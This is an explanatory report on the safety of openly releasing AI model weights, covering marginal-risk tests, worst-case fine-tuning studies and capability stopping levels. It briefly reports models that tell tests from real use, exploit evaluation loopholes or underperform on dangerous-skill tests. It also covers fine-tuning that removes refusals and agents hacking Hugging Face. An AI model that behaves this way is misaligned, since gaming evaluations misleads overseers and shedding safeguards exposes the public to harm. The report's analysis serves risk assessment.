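# Can the open release of highly capable AI models be made safe?

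## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, usually called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer runs and can monitor or shut off. The assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Many of the strongest Chinese models, and some American ones, are open-weight. As models get better at tasks such as breaking into computer systems, developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether publication of weights has to stop at some level of ability.

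### What a download contains

A modern AI model is a network of simple arithmetic units in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training begins with random weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, until the network performs well. Nobody chooses the final numbers or can read them the way a programmer reads code. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) illustrates this in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes, and a person who opens the files with the right tools sees enormous grids of numbers.

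Such a file is very expensive to make but almost free to copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights takes a little over three hours on a gigabit connection.

Anyone who has the file can run the model on a private or rented computer without the developer knowing. They can also compress it by storing each number with fewer digits, which reduces the memory it needs but makes its answers somewhat worse. They can fine-tune it too, which means training it further with the same error-shrinking procedure on a far smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and speakers of a small language might fine-tune one on their own texts. Users can also fine-tune a model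 to stop refusing harmful requests, often without much trouble.

Nothing technical stops the user from publishing the altered version. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, holds more than 3 million public models, and over 170,000 of them descend from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Both are the site's own autumn figures, as reported in the Chinese news article *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

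Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can transfer some of the other model's ability without anyone sharing its weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that American developers of closed models sell American developers of open models the right to distill them.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most are not. Open-source software comes with source code that programmers can read and correct, usually under a licence with few conditions. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training code and data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model or find out what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Licences also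 vary. Moonshot lets most businesses use Kimi K3 freely but sets extra conditions for services above a certain revenue or number of users, while DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4-Pro under the very permissive MIT licence. "Open release" usually means any publication of weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the code and data are included.

### Degrees of access

Several arrangements lie between keeping a model inside the laboratory and letting anybody copy it. The scale below is a condensed version of one from Bengio and colleagues.

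| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Type requests into the developer's app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt a version of the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
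| Published weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | All of that, and study or repeat the training | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The big difference in control is between hosted fine-tuning and published weights. A customer who fine-tunes through a hosted service changes how the model behaves, sometimes a lot, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can inspect the customer's training examples, test the resulting model and stop serving it. The developer can later tighten any of the arrangements in the first four rows, but nobody can tighten those in the last two.

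A model can fit several rows of the table at once, or move down it over time. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, available to paying users on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights loses four powers, the most immediate of which is the ability to see what people do with the model. A company that runs a model as a service can scan requests and answers, keep logs and look for patterns of abuse. Anthropic, for instance, runs automated systems that screen requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's digest of an MIT Technology Review article. A downloaded copy has no such screening unless its new owner adds it.

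A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to exclude users. Anthropic can close the account of a customer it catches misusing its models, but a developer can't cut off someone running a private copy. Running a monitored service alongside the published weights, as Moonshot does, recovers little of this power, because the people with the most to hide can use an unmonitored copy instead.

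The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Products built on the old version keep its flaws until the businesses behind them switch, and anyone who benefits from a flaw has a reason to keep the old version.

The last power is the ability to recall a model. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers. But a takedown doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites, so a determined person will probably still find one. This matters most for abilities that nobody noticed by the day of release. If testers discover that a closed model can do something dangerous, its developer can promptly restrict it. If the model's weights are open, the developer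 can only warn people, because it can't restrict copies they have already downloaded.

Releasing a model's weights can also affect other developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may use an open-weight model to search for weaknesses that similar closed models share. The search is easier on a copy the attackers fully control than on a service whose operator monitors its use.

### What users gain

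Most of the benefits come from the same loss of developer control. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records or client files to another company. Users also decide when to change versions. When Amazon (2026) announced its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, it reported that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data.

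Price is another attraction, although the size of the saving depends on the comparison. 凤凰网科技, citing the Hugging Face figures, reports that open models cost about a tenth as much as the best closed ones in some uses. In a test of web-page design, for example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $50 for Claude Fable 5. That is a favourable case for the open model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calculated from the price lists that Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own service costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

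Some research requires access to a model's weights. To trace how a model arrives at an answer, a scientist has to record its internal computations, and perhaps alter some of them to see what changes, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow. Open weights also let far more people look for faults, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them. Sometimes an open model is useful because it lacks a filter. When agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because the company's questions set off the security filters of closed models, according to *Media Monitor*.

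For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues suggest that such benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It is harder to decide whether to release the strongest models.

### Who publishes what in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the beginning of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a combined index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, which put it about three months behind Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model, which scored 368. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. These rankings change quickly. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that the leading open-weight model in late September was from Xiaomi, a maker of electronics and electric cars.

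A single score also hides large differences in how well a model performs on different tasks. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks in one software engineering test, slightly more than Fable 5.2. But it solved 35.7% of a set of scientific computing tasks, about half as many as Fable 5.2.

Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, supply most of the capable open-weight models. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, lists 4 September as the release date of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights. In the United States, Meta, which first became known for open models with Llama, now publishes Muse Spark Open. Thinking Machines, a younger company, publishes the Inkling models, and the chipmaker Nvidia publishes the Nemotron series. Mistral, in France, publishes Mistral Large 4.

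A company can release the weights of some of its models and keep others closed. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss, its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019, but it keeps its flagship GPT-6 Astra closed. Google also keeps its leading Gemini models closed, and Anthropic does the same with Claude, so the most capable systems are still closed.

Companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in it, which doesn't make their arguments wrong but does mean they aren't neutral. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and its head, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models.

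### Downloading is not the same as running

Few people can run the largest of these models at home. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into 896 smaller networks, of which only 16 work at each step. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because any of the 896 may be needed next and so all of them must be kept in fast memory. 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the cost of running open models, reports that K3 needs more than 2 terabytes of this memory and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres. The article puts the price of the chips alone at about 26 million yuan (about $3.6 million). 快刀青衣 estimates 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and adds that the chips draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than an ordinary household's supply. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters.

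Other strong models need less hardware. DeepSeek V4-Pro fits on 16 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators and GLM-5.2 on eight. 字母榜 prices a complete eight-H200 machine at 1.88 million yuan, or about $260,000. Most downloads are of much smaller models. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports Hugging Face's summer figures, in which models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads among models of known size. Models with over 100 billion parameters, which the dispute about dangerous capabilities mainly concerns, account for just 1%.

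The cost of the hardware is not a safeguard, though. Many companies, any government and some criminal groups can afford a few million dollars. Anyone else can rent computing power in a data centre, or pay a firm that runs open models for customers, for a small fraction of the purchase price. Such a firm can monitor what its customers ask, much as the developer of a closed model can, but the open model's original developer has no say in whether it does.

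Two separate questions remain. The first is whether releasing a highly capable model can be safe at all, since the developer has to decide before anyone knows all the ways people will use and modify it, and can't reverse the decision. The second is what arrangement among developers and governments could last, since one company's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model a few months later.

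## What counts as a safe release, and how it is tested

Someone who calls a release safe may mean that it adds little danger, that the world is in little danger once the model is out, or that the model does more good than harm. A model can meet one of these standards while failing another.

### Three standards

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk after the release, including the risk that existed before it. Suppose ten downloadable models can already guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. An eleventh model with the same skill has a low marginal risk because the amateur gains almost nothing from it, but the absolute risk to hospitals may still be high.

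Marginal risk is a difference, so it depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several: human performance on the same tasks, the models available at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A model can seem much riskier than those of 2023 but no riskier than last month's. Percentage increases can also mislead, because they leave out the size of the original risk. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

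Absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and data on them is scarce. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which precautions or release rules change. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Such a threshold neither measures how likely a catastrophe is nor sets an acceptable likelihood. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every developer scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

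Under the third standard, a release counts as safe if its benefits exceed its harms. This can allow a fairly risky model that is very useful and rule out a less risky one that offers users nothing new. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows the company to adjust its recommended security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The benefits and harms are hard to compare because they are so different. Cheaper software and better research are near-certain gains for many people, whereas the harm that worries critics most is a disaster of unknown probability, which would also hit people who never used the model.

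### Where the marginal-risk test came from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) introduced the test to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was already on the internet, so the finding alone didn't show that the models had made anyone less safe.

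They proposed six steps for assessing a possible misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

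They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that this didn't make the six wrong, but none of them was enough on its own to show an added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made convincing fakes easy for people with no skill in photo editing and could run on a phone.

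Their first verdict is now less convincing because it explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. The balance may still favour defenders, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

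The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. In the report's chapter on method, *AI Model Weights*, the agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines. It also had to come from future open models and add to the risk from those already published.

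NTIA wanted to avoid rules that were stricter for open models than for equally risky alternatives, but it added that the existence of unsafe models didn't make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one. Its full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

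The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure for openness. Companies also wrote the idea into their safety policies, including policies for closed models. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks indicated that they took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

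These policies often leave the baseline unclear. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The choice matters a great deal over a long series of releases.

### How small increases add up

A rule might allow any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk already present. If the starting risk is 1 and each new model adds exactly 5%, the risk after *n* releases is 1.05ⁿ.

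| Release | Total risk afterwards | Increase over the previous total | Increase as a share of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5th | 1.28 | 5% | 6.1% |
| 10th | 1.63 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 15th | 2.08 | 5% | 9.9% |
| 20th | 2.65 | 5% | 12.6% |

All twenty releases pass because each one raises the baseline for the next, yet the risk ends up about 2.65 times as high as it began. If the baseline had stayed at the starting level and the total increase had been limited to 10%, the second release would have failed.

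Whether 2.65 times the starting risk is tolerable depends on the starting risk. A yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000 would rise to about 1 in 38,000, and a chance of 1 in 100 would rise to about 1 in 38, but the marginal test gives the same result in both cases.

The example leaves out improvements in defences. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, they nearly cancel out the 5% increase, and after twenty rounds the risk is about 0.95 times its original level. Nobody can measure such risks to within 5%, so a developer could easily mistake an increase of 10% for one of 5%.

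The second edition of the safety report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accepts that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable. It also states that a release's effect on risk is hard to estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects using comparisons with earlier open releases to justify new ones, calling the practice a slippery slope.

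A marginal risk can be small because the total risk is already high. In an example adapted from the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96%, so each developer can truthfully report that it adds just 3.2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

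Defenders of open release reply that blocking a model achieves nothing if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. An attacker who can't get the new model will use the existing one, and everyone else loses whatever the new model would have done better.

This argument is strong for a model that really is no worse than its predecessors, and the arithmetic above doesn't refute it. But in that example every model is slightly worse than the last, so the argument doesn't cover the first model to reach a dangerous level or the ones that each go a little beyond it. It also applies only to one developer acting alone. If every developer near a dangerous level held back, together they could reduce the risk even though no single decision would.

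Even equally capable models can pose different risks. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, may find it awkward to run, or may combine two models with different strengths. Their argument concerns companies that weaken safeguards to match a rival, but it also applies to the release of new weights. A model that matches an existing one but runs on a cheap computer makes the same ability available to more people.

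### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other developers had often reported the rate at which a model refused harmful requests, but this is a poor guide to the safety of an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals.

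OpenAI therefore altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests, and gave versions of it extra training in either biology or hacking. It assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't have built such a model from scratch. It then tested whether the altered versions reached its High threshold, and whether they were more capable than existing open-weight models.

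The biology tests measured whether the model had practical laboratory knowledge, could find errors in experimental procedures, and could answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. One new test used 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that weren't available online, and compared the model's score with those of 12 experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. The comparison models were three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

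The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and scored lower on the other internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, it was about equal to o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though on several tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

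The hacking results were weaker. On professional-level puzzles, where the task is to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, extra training produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early, more than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

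According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High in either field, and the company released it. The study supports a modest claim about marginal risk. The comparison was tilted against gpt-oss, because the rival open models got no extra training and so probably looked less capable than they could have been. The evidence on absolute risk is weaker, because it depends on how much ability the team managed to draw out. Wallace and colleagues warned developers to watch absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. They added that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

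### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), and followed it with the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models of the time. The company therefore mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, as it explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

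It first ran its own tests. One set measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered a wide range of misuse, including misuse of models that operate software tools. A third paired harmful requests with similar-looking innocent ones in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

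Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested the models' weapons and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could tell when they were being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. The organisations that tested safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

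Thinking Machines also made fine-tuned versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests, and repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling would make a known ability easier to use, for example by accepting images and sound, and concluded that it wouldn't do so significantly.

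Outside testers make this assessment more credible than a purely internal one. But nearly all its findings are comparisons, and "no worse than other open models" is reassuring only if the other models are fairly safe. OpenAI, by contrast, measured gpt-oss against a fixed threshold as well as against other models. The open models available for comparison also changed in the eleven months between the two releases. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in the same month as Inkling. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

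### Why a test can understate the risk

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger's view that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that fails at a dangerous task may still be able to do it, because the testers may have prompted it badly. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it couldn't confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

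Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation produces low scores. Wallace and colleagues had a large budget and OpenAI's best training methods, but listed several ways they might still have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had improved results by letting models divide a job among several assistants. A determined group with better data or a year to experiment might draw more ability out of the same weights.

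How much elicitation a test needs depends on which attackers the tester has in mind. Zhang argues that developers often leave this unstated, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test designed around a lone amateur can't show what a well-funded team could do. The amateur may also be able to use that team's work, because the team can publish its altered model for others to download.

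The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model will look safer than it is if it behaves more cautiously during tests, and less capable than it is if it underperforms on tests of dangerous skills. Fine-tuning a model to comply removes ordinary refusals, but it doesn't prove that the model is performing at its full ability.

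A model can also gain skills after it is tested. Anyone who has the weights can train the model on more data, connect it to better software or combine it with other models. Further training can make a large difference. Z.ai, for example, achieved GLM-5.3's gains by further training a base model it had already published. A test of published weights therefore shows what people could do with them at the time, using the methods the testers knew.

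Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Most biology tests consist of written questions, and a model that answers them well may be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for important steps. High scores on such tests don't show that a novice could complete the whole process.

Observed harm would be better evidence, but by then the weights have been released. NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model. For the same reason, the lack of a catastrophe so far offers limited reassurance. Years of widespread use do reveal something about the models people used, but much less about a more capable successor. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe as evidence of safety,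 which is a little too strong for models already in wide use.

### Testing in proportion to capability

Thorough testing is expensive, and most open-weight models are far from dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes scaling the amount of testing according to how close a model's capabilities are to those of the best closed models. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, which would have to follow such rules.

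Under the proposal, a model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model about as capable as the best closed models would go through standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and oversight by the developer and the community. The developer would test again after any material change to the training data, training methods, tools or release method.

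Tse and colleagues also want lower dangerous-capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed model's developer can block some misuse after release, which leaves a margin for error that open weights lack. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it, and by how well society could withstand the result.

The scale is a sensible way to allocate limited testing effort, but on its own it would repeat the problem of the moving baseline. As closed models improve, models that would once have needed the fullest testing come to count as "well below the frontier". The framework partly guards against this. Under it, developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, such as those for biological threats, however capable frontier models are. They should also review periodically whether cumulative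 progress has changed the level at which release is acceptable.

Closed models are also a questionable baseline for marginal risk, because their abilities aren't freely available. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. An equally capable open-weight model would not have advanced the frontier, but it would have given most attackers abilities they couldn't get before. For its biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it. This comparison is reasonable if the closed model's safeguards are easy to get around, but the better they work, the more an equally capable open release adds to the risk.

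## The argument that open release must stop at some capability level

Few people who want open release to end object to the models that most users download today. They worry about a later level of ability, at which publishing a model's weights would put too many lives at risk. Their argument has five premises:

1. Openly released models keep getting stronger.
2. At some level, a model lets a small group cause a catastrophe.
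3. Once the weights are out, nobody can keep such groups from using that ability.
4. Some of them will try.
5. Defences will not hold the harm to an acceptable level.

The conclusion is that developers must stop publishing weights before their models reach that level. This section gives a short history of the argument and then discusses premises 1, 2 and 4. The following sections discuss premise 3, which depends on whether safeguards can survive in weights that an attacker controls, and premise 5, which depends on how quickly and how well defenders respond.

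### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the argument in two papers. The earlier one, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), appeared when openness in AI mostly meant publishing algorithms and source code. Bostrom judged the near-term effects of this openness to be mostly good, but worried that in the long term technology might reach a stage where attack is much cheaper than defence. His example is a microorganism that is inexpensive to engineer and prohibitively costly to protect against. The more independent groups have the necessary technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, whether in war, for blackmail or by accident.

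Bostrom also suggested that a project might start out open and close "at the appropriate time", which is similar to the idea of a stopping level. However, a developer who may close the project later has not committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and that commitment is one reason to favour openness.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the worry in general form with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way. Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have agreed without a reason, and giving the reason would have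 spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, by people with grievances and by some who just wanted to see what would happen.

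Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough away from its present condition. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing a terrible crime, and no institution reliably solves global coordination problems. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

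A model with published weights resembles an easy bomb in that nobody can take it back. The two differ, at least for a while, because a company that trains a model can decide whether anyone else gets the file, while Szilard couldn't prevent other physicists from having the same idea.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to the release of AI models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits in most software and AI development, but expected some models in the near future to carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They concluded that developers should not openly release these models, "at least not initially". By extreme risks they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, a much lower bar than Bostrom's. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably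 not yet reached the critical level.

### Are openly released models getting stronger?

Hacking offers the clearest evidence, because government testers have tested successive open-weight models on the same exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3, released a month later, averaged 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American closed models averaged 28.5.

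According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

The general ability of open models has also risen. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Large models are expensive to run, but smaller models later match their performance. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

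The trend depends on a few companies, though, and they could choose differently. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) described an unspoken consensus among American companies to publish weights only for models behind the frontier. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, and Meta delayed its largest open model. Governments are taking an interest too. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a Chinese proposal to require government approval before companies share frontier models abroad. It would automatically approve open-source technology, so it would change little at first, but it would give the government a means of control.

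A developer can also limit one dangerous skill while the model improves at everything else. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks. It is unknown how strong it would have been without the reduction.

Openly released models have kept getting stronger, and a policy for future releases should assume that they will continue to. But this assumption is a forecast about what companies and governments will permit, and it could be wrong.

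### Could a small group cause a catastrophe?

Premise 2 is only that such a level exists. This is hard to deny, because a model that could do all the intellectual work of a large weapons programme would give five people the expertise of hundreds. The policy question is whether expertise is the main thing small groups lack.

How much a model can help an attacker depends on the weapon. A model can explain how a nuclear bomb works, but it can't supply the plutonium. Biological weapons need far less material, though they still need laboratory work that often goes wrong. Attacks on software need hardly any material.

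The severity of the harm a technology enables matters as well as how easy that harm is to cause. Bostrom compares two tasks that would each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive. If it is a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation probably doesn't last more than a few years. A technology can therefore make the world vulnerable by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy.

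Most of the evidence on biology comes from tests of knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Greenblatt noted that several models had outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology. Greenblatt guessed there was a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, at its full ability, could give amateurs substantial help. A similar doubt would apply to gpt-oss, which came close to o3 in OpenAI's biology tests.

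AI Frontiers argued in reply that evidence like this is too thin to justify restrictions. It noted that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had called AI's real-world effect on the making of pandemic germs unclear. The article also claimed that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. This objection still has force for biology, where the evidence is mostly test scores, but it is out of date for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

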